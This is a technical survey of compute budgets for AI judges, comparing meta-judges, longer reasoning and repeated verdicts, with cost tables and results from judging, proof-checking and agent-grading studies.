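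### Is a rationale easier to judge than an answer?

Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing a reported problem is easier than finding one. An objection points to a particular step, so the meta-judge can check that step without searching the whole proof. But this advantage applies only to verdicts that report an error. If a judge says a proof is sound, the meta-judge has to search the proof again for errors the judge missed, and if a judge prefers one poem to another, the meta-judge has even less to check.

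*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument on people and AI models. In the human experiment, 32 graduates worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some answered directly, some compared two answers before deciding, and some also read two such comparisons, called critiques. The researchers counted the last task, including the work that produced its inputs, as equivalent to five direct answers.

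On all five sets, people who read critiques were 1.6 to 8.8 points more accurate than a majority vote of five direct answers. With total effort held equal, they were only 0 to 4 points more accurate than a vote among critiques, a difference of fewer than three questions out of 64.

AI models gained less. The table shows how often, in percent, two small models reached the right answer on questions each found difficult, depending on whether their two inputs were right.

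| Inputs | Gemma 2 9B, reading answers | Gemma 2 9B, reading critiques | Qwen2.5 14B, reading answers | Qwen2.5 14B, reading critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3 | 89.8 | 98.4 | 97.1 |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3 | 46.5 | 55.5 | 55.7 |
| Both wrong | 13.6 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

When one input was right and the other wrong, Qwen was hardly better at judging critiques than at judging answers, and it did little better than chance at either. When both inputs were wrong, it almost never reached the right result. These models are old and weak by current standards, so a recent reasoning model would probably choose better.

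A rationale can also fit its verdict well when the verdict is wrong, so *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures fit and correctness separately. It uses natural-language inference, which tests whether one text implies another, to identify the verdict a rationale supports. It then compares that verdict with the judge's own and with the human label. A meta-judge that checks only whether the reasoning supports the judge's verdict would accept a coherent argument for a wrong verdict. To catch the error, it has to compare the rationale with the answer itself, which means repeating much of the original task.

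A meta-judge's task is much easier when it has a trusted explanation to compare against. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a meta-judge decided whether a judge and a person had failed a text for the same reason, and it agreed with trained raters on 98.6% of 300 cases. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly gives its meta-judge an expert's comments on each proof. Both methods are useful for testing and training judges, but neither shows that a meta-judge could do as well on a new item that no person has explained.

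A meta-judge may also improve a verdict by solving the problem again, with little help from the samples. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from problem-solving, not judging. Qwen3-4B was given eight attempts at each problem, of which at most three were right. Averaged over the paper's ten benchmarks, a majority vote scored 23%. The model scored 35% when it read the attempts and reasoned before answering, but 47% when it reasoned from scratch without seeing any attempts.

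When all eight attempts were wrong, the model reached the right answer 20% of the time after reading them. Wu and colleagues raised this to 41% by briefly training the model on the attempts before it answered. A wrong verdict may simply miss an error, without the useful intermediate steps that a wrong attempt at a mathematics problem can contain. A test of a synthesising meta-judge should therefore compare it with a fresh verdict from the same model, written with the same amount of reasoning.

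### What a meta-judge costs

The table adds a meta-judge to the earlier cost example, in which a judge reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 at gpt-oss-20b's prices. It assumes that the meta-judge costs the same per token and that a synthesising meta-judge also writes 500 tokens.

| Method | Dollars per million items | Equivalent number of plain verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Eight verdicts, plain vote | 1,120 | 8 |
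| Eight verdicts, one synthesis | 1,380 | 10 |
| Eight verdicts, each rated by a filter | 1,960 | 14 |

The filter uses more compute per sample because it rereads the question and answers each time. The extra compute was still worthwhile in DeepSeek's experiment, where eight filtered samples beat 32 plain ones. But 32 plain votes were only slightly better than eight, with a gain of 0.4 points, so the filter did not need to add much to beat them. Training such a filter also requires many labelled verdicts. If ties are possible, a developer who has some labels could first try calibrating the votes, which is much simpler.

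A synthesising meta-judge is cheaper but slower, because it can't start until all the verdicts are finished. In Morandi's test, ten parallel verdicts took about 8.3 seconds and the final synthesis took another 5.0.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) compared critique with voting as ways to label training data. Qwen3-32B checked each step of a mathematical solution, and the researchers used its labels to train smaller judges. One method took the majority verdict of 16 checks. Another used three calls, in which the model checked the solution once, criticised that check, and merged the criticism into a revised version. The scores measure how well the resulting judges located errors on ProcessBench, a set of expert-marked solutions. They are F1 percentages, calculated as the harmonic mean of the accuracies on correct and incorrect solutions.

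| Source of the training labels | Judge that writes only step labels | Judge that also writes reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, criticised and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Majority of 16 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Majority of 16, then criticised and revised | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Majority of 16 on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

For the first kind of judge, a single critique added 1.9 points, compared with 2.7 for 16 votes. For the second, it added 2.3, compared with 5.2. Those are good gains for three calls, although a majority vote of three might have done about as well. Adding a critique after the vote gained 0.3 points in one case and lost 1.3 in the other. For both judges, the best use of the 16 checks was to vote separately on each step rather than ask the model to review the result.

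Using a meta-judge only during training avoids having to run it on every new item. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train a Nemotron model to write Olympiad proofs, uses meta-verification to create training examples but leaves it out of the finished system.

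## Is a fixed budget better spent on longer thinking or on more verdicts?

A fixed budget is usually better spent on longer thinking while a judge's reasoning traces are too short to finish the work an item requires. Once most traces reach a conclusion, extra verdicts tend to help more. The evidence from judges is imprecise because most comparisons give the two methods different budgets. Studies of models that solve problems match the budgets more carefully but reach opposite conclusions, largely because they define "longer" differently.

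### What each option can change

A longer reasoning trace can change what the judge is able to work out, so it can raise the judge's item-level accuracy, q. Voting over repeated verdicts removes random variation around the judge's usual verdict but doesn't change q.

Suppose a judge has 16,000 output tokens for each item. On some items it checks the right things but makes random errors, so longer reasoning hardly helps. Other items need a long calculation that doesn't fit into 1,000 tokens. The table uses invented values of q for both kinds of items and treats the votes on each item as independent.

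| Split | Random slips: q | After voting | Long calculation: q | After voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 × 4,000 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 16 × 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

If 90% of the items involve random slips and the rest involve errors the judge repeats, 16 short verdicts score 86% and one long verdict scores 75.5%. If the two kinds of item are equally common, the short verdicts score 50% and the long one 77.5%. The best way to spend the budget therefore depends on why the judge is wrong, which you can't tell from its average accuracy. Real judges repeat many of their errors, so voting usually helps much less than it does on the random-slip items in this example.

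### What 16,000 tokens cost

The three splits use the same number of output tokens but differ in cost. The next table assumes a 6,000-token prompt, gpt-oss-20b's prices from the earlier example, and a writing speed of 100 tokens per second. It also assumes that when the server reuses the processed prompt, known as caching, the reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal input rate.

| Measure | 1 × 16,000 | 4 × 4,000 | 16 × 1,000 |
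|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens read | 6,000 | 24,000 | 96,000 |
| Dollars per million items, no caching | 1,780 | 2,320 | 4,480 |
| Dollars per million items, with caching | 1,780 | 1,834 | 2,050 |
| Seconds of writing, runs in parallel | 160 | 40 | 10 |

Without caching, 16 short verdicts would cost as much as a single trace of 43,000 tokens, and the 16,000-token trace would cost as much as only six short verdicts. Caching removes most of that difference. It works only for the part of the prompt that stays identical from the beginning, so when the order of the answers is swapped, the server has to process a second version of the prompt from the first answer onwards. This adds at most $162 to the last column.

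Long traces also take more computation per token. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computation needed for attention, the operation in which each new token draws on all earlier ones, grows with the square of the length. In the single long trace, the 16,000 written tokens attend to 224 million positions in total, compared with 104 million in the 16 short traces. A flat price per token doesn't reflect this difference, but a developer who runs the model on their own hardware would notice it.

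Waiting time may determine the choice before accuracy is considered. A chatbot that needs a verdict within 15 seconds can't use a reasoning trace that takes 160 seconds, but a developer who judges a benchmark overnight can ignore the wait.

### Checking every step or voting eight times

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim et al., 2025) comes closest here to an equal-budget test of judges. Its judges had to find the first error, if any, in each of ProcessBench's 3,400 mathematical solutions. An ordinary judge reads the whole solution, writes one reasoning trace and names the first faulty step. The voting method runs this judge eight times and takes the majority answer.

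Step-by-step judging uses the extra calls to check each step separately. For each step, the judge receives the problem and the solution up to that point, writes a trace about that step alone, and marks the step right or wrong. The verdict is the earliest step marked wrong. Solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so this takes about as many calls as eight votes. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

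| Judge | One trace | Majority of 8 | Step by step | Step by step with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Overall, checking each step beat eight votes for all four judges, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. It did better for every judge on the two hardest sets of problems, but voting did better for two of the four on GSM8K's grade-school problems. This fits the idea that extra reasoning matters most when a single reasoning trace can't cover all the necessary work.

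The budgets match in the number of calls, but Kim and colleagues did not equalize the tokens, and a call about one step may be shorter or longer than a call about the whole solution. Step-by-step judging also differs somewhat from longer thinking, because no call depends on the verdict of another and all of them can run at once, as votes can. But each call covers a different step, which the judge can't skim because it has to write about it. Voting on each step as well improved every judge further, though eight votes per step would take about 60 calls per solution.

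### More careful judging or more answers

Kim and colleagues also compared judging a few answers carefully with generating many and scoring them quickly. The quick judges, which they call direct evaluators, output scores without writing any reasoning. They chose among 64 answers, while the reasoning judges chose among eight. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over seven benchmarks and the three models that wrote the answers.

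| Judge | Answers to choose from | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1 | 38.2 |
| Direct, 27B, whole answer | 64 | 45.4 |
| Direct, 72B, step scores | 64 | 50.6 |
| Reasoning, 32B, whole answer | 8 | 51.1 |
| Reasoning, 32B, step by step | 8 | 50.3 |
| Reasoning, 32B, both scores averaged | 8 | 52.0 |

The reasoning judges roughly matched or beat the direct ones with an eighth of the answers. To compare compute, the paper multiplies each model's parameters by the tokens it writes. In its example, a 70-billion-parameter model writes 1,000 tokens per answer and a 7-billion-parameter judge writes 3,000 tokens about each one. Eight answers then cost

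8 × (70 × 10⁹ × 1,000 + 7 × 10⁹ × 3,000) = 7.28 × 10¹⁴

Writing 64 answers with the same model takes 4.48 × 10¹⁵ units of compute before any scoring, about six times as much. But the result depends on the sizes of the models. If a 7-billion-parameter model writes the answers and a 32-billion-parameter judge writes 3,000 tokens about each, eight judged answers take 8.2 × 10¹⁴ units, nearly twice the 4.5 × 10¹⁴ needed to write 64. The example also leaves out the tokens that the judge reads. This omission favours step-by-step judging, which rereads the problem for every step.

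Judging each answer step by step, with ten calls per answer, scored 50.3%, slightly below the 51.1% for a single reasoning trace about the whole answer. One reason is that a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right result. The researchers inspected 90 solutions that a step-by-step judge had rejected despite their correct final answers, and found that 44.4% of the flagged steps contained real errors.

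### Why switching thinking off is not an equal-budget test

*IF-RewardBench* tests both thinking and repeated verdicts with the same two judges. Disabling thinking lowered their rank correlations by 6 to 33%, and taking the majority of three verdicts raised them by 5 to 14%. Both changes start from one verdict with thinking, but the first removes a single reasoning trace and the second adds two, so the percentages don't show that thinking is worth about twice as much as voting. The benchmark doesn't report results for several non-thinking verdicts that together use as many tokens as one thinking verdict, or for one trace three times as long.

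The comparison also gives different results on the benchmark's two tasks. When GLM-4.6 checked one constraint at a time, thinking helped far more than the two extra votes. When it compared whole answers in pairs, the two extra votes helped more, raising its correlation by 0.027, while thinking raised it by 0.017, from 0.253 to 0.270.

Jayarao and colleagues' tests of small Qwen judges come closer to a fair comparison, at least in arithmetic. For the 4B judge, thinking improved accuracy far more than a vote over three non-thinking verdicts did, and it used less computation. This strongly supports spending the first extra tokens on a reasoning trace. It doesn't show whether the next 10,000 should go to longer thinking or more verdicts, but *Reward Reasoning Model* found that voting still helped judges that had already written full traces.

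### A search over checks

A judge can also combine longer thinking with more verdicts. *MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) judges computer code using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of moves and returns more often to those that have led to good results. Each move checks one aspect of the code, such as whether its logic covers everything the task requires, and ends in a yes or a no. Later checks can draw on earlier ones.

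The search builds eight sequences of up to nine moves each. To choose the next move, it mostly uses the standard formula

value = Q/N + α · √(ln N_parent / N)

Q is the total reward a move has earned, N is how often the search has tried it, and N_parent is how often the search has reached the point before it. The first term favours moves that have worked, and the second favours moves tried less often. Wang and colleagues set α to 3. Suppose one move has earned 3.3 in four tries and another has earned nothing in one. Their values are 2.7 and 3.8, so the search tries the second move next. With only eight sequences, the search therefore devotes much of its effort to less-tried moves.

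The reward comes from simulated test runs. GPT-4o writes test cases from the task description in advance. For each of three tests, the judge traces the code line by line seven times, as if running it, and takes the majority output. It predicts that the code is correct only if all three tests pass. A sequence earns a reward when the majority of its own checks, combined with an overall assessment, agrees with that prediction. Finally, the method draws one sequence at random, favoring those with higher rewards, and returns its verdict.

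The table shows what each part added for a 16B DeepSeek coding model on 100 competition-level programming tasks.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 41 |
| Majority over all the checks | 54 |
| Search, rewarded by agreement among answers | 65 |
| Search, rewarded by imagined test runs | 78 |
| The same, with the model also helping to choose moves | 80 |

A vote over different checks added 13 points, and the search and the test runs added the rest. The last step made a difference of two tasks out of 100, which could be chance. The starting accuracy is also unusually low, since a coin toss would score about 50%. On the same tasks, GPT-4o-mini rose from 65% to 76% and Llama-3.1-8B from 56% to 62%. These judges all saw a reference solution. Without one, the DeepSeek model rose from 49% to 71%.

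Wang and colleagues report that their method used 2,065 reasoning tokens per task, plus 412 for the test runs, against 5,631 for OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 75%. The 412 appears to be adjusted for running the tests in parallel, which would make it a better guide to waiting time than to total compute. The method's total compute is also higher than these figures because GPT-4o works on the test cases before the search. The experiment shows that well-chosen checks can beat a plain vote, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the budget.

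### Conflicting evidence from problem-solving

The remaining comparisons use models that solve problems. A judge may behave differently, but these studies help to explain when each axis should win.

Mirtaheri and colleagues give a theoretical argument for longer thinking. In their task, a model must find which of two targets is connected to a starting point in a graph made of two separate parts. In the simplest version, each part is a single path of length L. The researchers assume that the model learns about the graph only by looking up one point's neighbours at a time. With L − 1 lookups it can always answer correctly, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer its accuracy is exactly 50%. Voting over any number of these short attempts leaves accuracy at 50%, because none of them contains any information about the answer.

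A harder version has a row of d junctions, and at each one the model must guess which branch is shorter. A short attempt succeeds only if it guesses right often enough, so its advantage over a coin toss shrinks exponentially as d grows. Small advantages take many votes to amplify. A model that is right 51% of the time needs about 460 votes for its majority to be right two-thirds of the time, and at 50.1% it needs about 46,000. Matching one long chain can therefore take a number of short ones that grows exponentially with d.

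The paper acknowledges that the lookup assumption is a simplification without direct proof, but its experiments showed the same pattern in three open 32B models. The models needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach, much as Thinking Jev restated the task. Once the chains were long enough, parallel sampling became the more efficient option.

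Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found a large advantage for voting. They used the "Wait" method to make small models think for longer. On grade-school mathematics, a 1.5B model scored 82.2% with its natural traces, which averaged 385 tokens. Extending the traces to 1,100 tokens raised accuracy to 87.3%, but extending them to about 16,000 lowered it to 70.3%. Spending the same 16,000 tokens on independent traces and a majority vote raised accuracy about 10 points above the starting level, which was 22 points higher than the extended traces scored. Those traces were about 40 times their natural length, so the result is weak evidence about traces that need 16,000 tokens to finish.

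Researchers at Google DeepMind studied another kind of sequential scaling, in which the model completes a solution and then answers again with its earlier work in view. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that independent solutions did better on competition mathematics and programming, and they tested three explanations:

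- Parallel sampling might win only because it ends with a vote or a selection. Giving the sequential solutions the same treatment did not close the gap.
- Earlier solutions make the prompt longer, which might confuse the model. But adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at about 62–63%.
- The model might explore less after seeing its earlier answers. Its later solutions were indeed more alike than independent ones, and it sometimes repeated a wrong answer almost word for word.

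The third explanation fits best, but the comparison matched only the number of solutions. The model wrote much shorter traces in later rounds, sometimes averaging under 2,000 tokens, so the sequential method also used less thinking.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite result with a similar method. Across five open models and three tests, refining earlier attempts beat making independent ones in 43 of 45 configurations. The largest gap was on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with refinement and 30.0% with independent attempts. On graduate-level science questions, the gaps were often only 1 to 4 points.

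Each attempt had a cap of 4,096 tokens, which may explain much of the difference. A hard competition problem can take more than that, so an independent attempt may stop before reaching an answer, while a refinement can continue from where the last attempt stopped. The matched budget also counts only the tokens the model writes, not those it reads. If every attempt fills its cap, the model rereads up to 61,000 tokens of earlier attempts over six rounds of refinement, and none in independent runs.

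| Study | What the longer option does | What the parallel option does | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Lets one chain run long enough to finish | Samples chains that are too short | Longer |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Forces a finished chain to continue | Samples finished chains | Parallel |
| Gu and colleagues | Answers again after a finished solution | Samples finished solutions | Parallel |
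| Sharma and Chopra | Refines attempts capped at 4,096 tokens | Samples attempts with the same cap | Longer |

The results are compatible if the deciding factor is whether a single run can finish before it is cut off. This explanation is an inference from four different set-ups, and the cap's role in the last one is untested.

The better use of a budget may also depend on the type of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute and found that parallel attempts helped most on questions the model answers from the prompt alone, and least on tasks where it acts in a computer environment that changes as it works. Most judging is of the first kind, though a judge that installs and tests a program is doing the second.

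### Why a perfect selector is not a vote

Some studies of repeated sampling report pass@k, the score a perfect selector would get, which can be far higher than the score from a vote. Kim and colleagues had a 7B reasoning model choose among eight of its own answers to AIME 2024 problems. Its accuracy rose from 50.0% to between 66.7% and 73.3%, depending on what it read. A perfect selector would have scored 83.3%.

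Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k verdicts is right, is meaningless for a judge with two possible verdicts. A judge that tosses a coin has a pass@16 of 99.998%. On an item where each verdict has a 30% chance of being right (q = 0.3), pass@16 is 99.7%, but the majority of 16 independent verdicts is right only 5% of the time. A selector that could always pick the right verdict would make the judge unnecessary. A fair comparison is between the verdict of one long trace and the result of a vote or another rule that works without labels.

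### Choosing from two measured gains

A developer with labelled items doesn't need to settle the general debate. From the current setting, with traces of length L and k votes, they can measure what each change adds per dollar:

gain from length = [A(L′, k) − A(L, k)] / [C(L′, k) − C(L, k)]

gain from votes = [A(L, k′) − A(L, k)] / [C(L, k′) − C(L, k)]

A is accuracy, C is the full cost including the prompt, and L′ and k′ are the next settings to try. The developer makes the change with the larger gain and then measures again.

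The table gives an example with the 6,000-token prompt and no caching. The accuracies are invented, and costs are in dollars per million items.

| Change | Accuracy (%) | Extra cost | Points per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one 1,000-token verdict to one of 4,000 | 70 to 76 | 300 | 2.0 |
| From one 1,000-token verdict to three | 70 to 72 | 560 | 0.36 |
| From one 4,000-token verdict to one of 16,000 | 76 to 77 | 1,200 | 0.08 |
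| From one 4,000-token verdict to three | 76 to 78.4 | 1,160 | 0.21 |

The developer would first lengthen the judge's reasoning to 4,000 tokens and then add verdicts. With a different judge or a longer prompt, the order could reverse.

To measure the gains reliably, the test should compare one vote with three, since a second vote adds nothing on its own. The reasoning lengths should be far enough apart to get past the flat start of the curve. L should be the average number of tokens the judge actually wrote, and any setting that is too slow should be excluded from the start. The gains from longer reasoning and from more votes should be measured on the same labelled items, with a paired margin of error. If neither gain is clearly above zero, it makes sense to choose the setting that uses the fewest tokens.

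## Which judging tasks gain from more compute?

Judges gain most from extra compute on tasks where they have to work something out, such as checking a calculation, tracing a program or testing the steps of a proof. They gain little when the verdict is obvious from the text, when it depends on information they don't have, or when people disagree about the right verdict. Wrong labels can also make measured accuracy look flat while the judge is improving.

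### How wrong labels hide a gain

A judge's headroom, or room to improve, depends partly on how many of the labels are right. Suppose each item has two possible verdicts, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the judge is right with probability a. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels, its verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

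When the share of wrong labels, e, is 0.25, a judge with a true accuracy of 0.80 scores 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65. If its true accuracy rises to 0.90, it scores 0.70. A 10-point gain in true accuracy therefore raises the score by only 5 points, and detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many items. A perfect judge would score 0.75, only 5 points more than the improved judge. In general, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2e.

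The formula fails if the judge tends to repeat the labels' mistakes, for instance because a similar model wrote the labels. The judge's score is then too high, and correcting the labels lowers it.

A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may still have headroom. If two people each choose wrongly with probability e, independently, they agree on a share g = (1 − e)² + e² of items. Solving for the score of a perfect judge gives

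ceiling = 1 − e = (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2

When people agree on 80% of items, a judge's measured accuracy against their labels can reach at most about 89%. Combining several people's labels raises that limit. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored 168 images. Corrected for chance, the judge's agreement with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, and agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.53. The judge's agreement with the majority of the four was 0.73.

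Wrong labels can reverse the order of two judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev, the decision model that writes no reasoning, with OpenAI's GPT-6 and other judges. One test used HaluEval, where the judge decides whether supplied evidence supports an answer. On a subset of 240 answers, a team member who could not see the labels or the verdicts rechecked every item on which Jev or GPT-6 disagreed with the label. Both judges disagreed with the label on 26 items, and the evidence did not support 24 of those labels. A perfect judge would therefore have scored at most 90% under the original labels, which gave Jev 87.5% and GPT-6 86.7%. With the corrected labels, Jev scored 95.8% and GPT-6 98.3%. The recheck covered few of the items on which both judges matched the label, so both corrected scores may be slightly too high.

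### The same judge with and without reasoning

The 32B judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* beat DirectJudge, its control without reasoning, by only 0.8 points on RewardBench overall, but there were much larger differences within categories. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Category | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 7B, 16 votes | 32B, direct | 32B, reasoning | 32B, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
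| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 92.1 | 96.1 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 69.7 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 89.5 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 90.9 | 98.3 | 98.6 |

The 7B judge gained 10.5 points on the Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code, and the 32B judge gained 7.4. The other categories show no consistent benefit. The 32B judge lost 4.0 points on Chat Hard and the 7B judge lost 4.8 on Safety, but neither loss appeared at the other size. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, so the 32B judge's loss is about 18 pairs and could partly be chance.

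With voting, the 32B judge matched DirectJudge again on ordinary chat. On Chat Hard, voting recovered only 0.3 of the 4.0 points lost, so most of the errors there must recur from run to run.

*Reasoning Is Not Free*, from May 2026, made a similar comparison without training a judge. It ran Qwen3 models of three sizes on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, with thinking on and off and nearly identical prompts. The non-thinking judges still wrote a short explanation. On all three benchmarks, mathematics and coding gained the most from the extra tokens, while safety and knowledge gained little and sometimes lost accuracy. The next table gives overall accuracy in percent. The token ratio is the number of tokens the judge generated with thinking on divided by the number with it off.

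| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 8.3 | about 19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 4.5 | about 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 5.7 | about 6 |

The smallest judge gained the most points but needed far more compute per point, relative to its use without thinking. Each additional multiple of the non-thinking compute added about 0.5 points for the 1.7B judge and about 1.1 for the 8B judge.

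Three of the paper's examples show why the benefit of thinking depends on the subject. In the first, two answers gave different counts of how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The non-thinking judge chose the more detailed answer despite its miscount, while the thinking judge calculated 7 + 1 = 8 and chose correctly. In the second, one answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, and both judges correctly chose iron oxide. The third was a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The non-thinking judge chose correctly, but the thinking judge chose a different option because it focused too much on the tuning fork's frequency.

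### Sending only some items to a reasoning judge

If reasoning helps on some items and hurts on others, a developer can do better by choosing for each item whether the judge should reason. *Reasoning Is Not Free* trains a small neural network to choose between thinking and non-thinking modes from a numerical representation of the question and both answers. Training rewards correct verdicts and subtracts a penalty for tokens. The penalty rises whenever average token use exceeds the budget.

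Because new items may differ from the training set, the method also gives more weight to training items that the chosen mode judged wrongly:

weight ∝ exp((average reward − reward) / τ)

The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. With τ = 1, the setting for the main benchmark tests, a wrongly judged item counts 2.7 times as much as a correctly judged one.

The paper's most complete figures are for a Llama model as the non-thinking judge and a DeepSeek-trained reasoning version of Llama as the thinking judge.

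| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Never think | 67.3 | 1.00 |
| Choose at random | 73.0 | 2.44 |
| Trained choice, budget of 2 | 79.4 | 2.05 |
| Trained choice, budget of 3 | 80.9 | 2.89 |
| Always think | 79.9 | 4.12 |

The trained router came within 0.6 points of the accuracy of constant thinking while using half the compute. With a larger budget, it was slightly more accurate than constant thinking, which is possible only because the thinking judge gets some items wrong that the non-thinking judge gets right. With the Qwen3 judges and a budget of 4, the trained router beat the best competing router by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

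Asking the judge itself whether it needed to think was useless. The Qwen3 models answered yes for at least 99.5% of items.

Li and colleagues used Jev's probabilities for the same purpose. They accepted Jev's verdict when its probability was high and otherwise used GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, they sent 31% to GPT-6 and scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On the harder pairs in JudgeBench, they had to send 65%.

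### Grading computer-use agents

An average can hide opposite trends even within a single judging task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of AI agents operating a computer, for example editing a presentation and then attaching it to an email. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals. For every step, the judge decides which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

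The judge reads a whole recording at once, with a screenshot for each of about 55 steps. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three OpenAI models tested. The scores are macro-F1 percentages, which average the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that the rarer label counts as much as the more common one.

| Effort | Tokens written | Target | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Average |
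|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,069 | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 |
| Low | 2,706 | 95.8 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 86.8 | 78.4 |
| Medium | 3,631 | 96.8 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 91.3 | 80.1 |
| High | 4,900 | 97.0 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 93.3 | 81.5 |
| Extra high | 7,072 | 97.2 | 65.3 | 71.6 | 93.8 | 82.0 |
| Maximum | 12,004 | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 |
| Human reviewer | – | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.4 |

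Judgments of completion improved by 26.5 points, and most of that gain came with the first step up from no reasoning. Judgments of the target were already near the human level and had little room to improve. Judgments of progress got worse at low reasoning effort and recovered only at high effort.

The two smaller models had the same dip in their progress scores, and GPT-5.6 Terra's was large enough to lower its average. Terra scored 77.2% with no reasoning, 75.6% at low effort and 77.1% at high effort, so only the top two settings clearly improved on no reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small allowance cuts the written reasoning short, while a model that writes none still reasons internally. The token counts fit this explanation. At low effort, Terra wrote about 650 more tokens than with no reasoning, or only 12 per step to make four decisions. At maximum effort, it wrote about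 300 more per step.

The two larger models judged feasibility less accurately with more reasoning effort. Human annotators marked 15.3% of the labels as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. At maximum effort, then, it caught at most about a third of the infeasible cases. More reasoning made Sol more optimistic, perhaps because a longer search turns up more routes that might work, such as a menu the agent hasn't opened. Wang and colleagues point out that feasibility is partly a matter of opinion, but disagreement between people explains only a small part of the gap, since a human reviewer scored 91.6%.

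Each judgment counts only if the one before it was right, so the later columns cover slightly different steps at each effort level. The researchers ran each setting only once, although in early tests the average varied by no more than 0.6 points between runs.

When prompts are long, longer reasoning is cheaper than repeated verdicts. Sol read about 145,000 tokens per recording at every setting, so going from no reasoning to maximum effort raised the cost of the whole test only from $189 to $250. Without caching, a second verdict with no reasoning for each recording would have added $189.

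### Comparing the task types

The table summarizes the evidence for six types of task, including results from earlier experiments.

| Task | Longer reasoning | Repeated verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Large gains when the judge must derive the result | Modest gains, largest in mathematics |
| Checking steps in a proof | Large gains for some judges | No gain on the hardest proofs |
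| Instruction constraints | Gains that vary with the judge and prompt | Small gains from three to five votes |
| Factual claims | Little gain without the relevant facts | Little gain |
| Agent trajectories | Large gains on completion, losses on feasibility | Small gains, larger for coding sessions |
| Preference and style | Some protection against misleading style | Almost no gain on human taste |

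**Mathematics and code.** Comparing Jev with GPT-6 helps to explain why these subjects gain so much from more compute. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, refusals and claims with evidence supplied, but it was 12.9 points behind on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles. This evidence is only indirect, because the two models differ in more than reasoning.

The gap also varies within a subject. Both judges scored 99–100% on RewardBench's code pairs, where the bug is visible in the text, but Jev was 21.4 points behind on JudgeBench's programming problems, where the judge has to trace what the code does.

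Li and colleagues also sorted items by how many of 13 other judges got them wrong. Jev and GPT-6 both scored almost 100% on items that none of the other judges got wrong. Both scored 9.6% on items that at least ten got wrong, but many of those items had doubtful labels. Nearly all of GPT-6's advantage came from the items in between, and it led by 13 to 15 points on those that three to nine judges got wrong.

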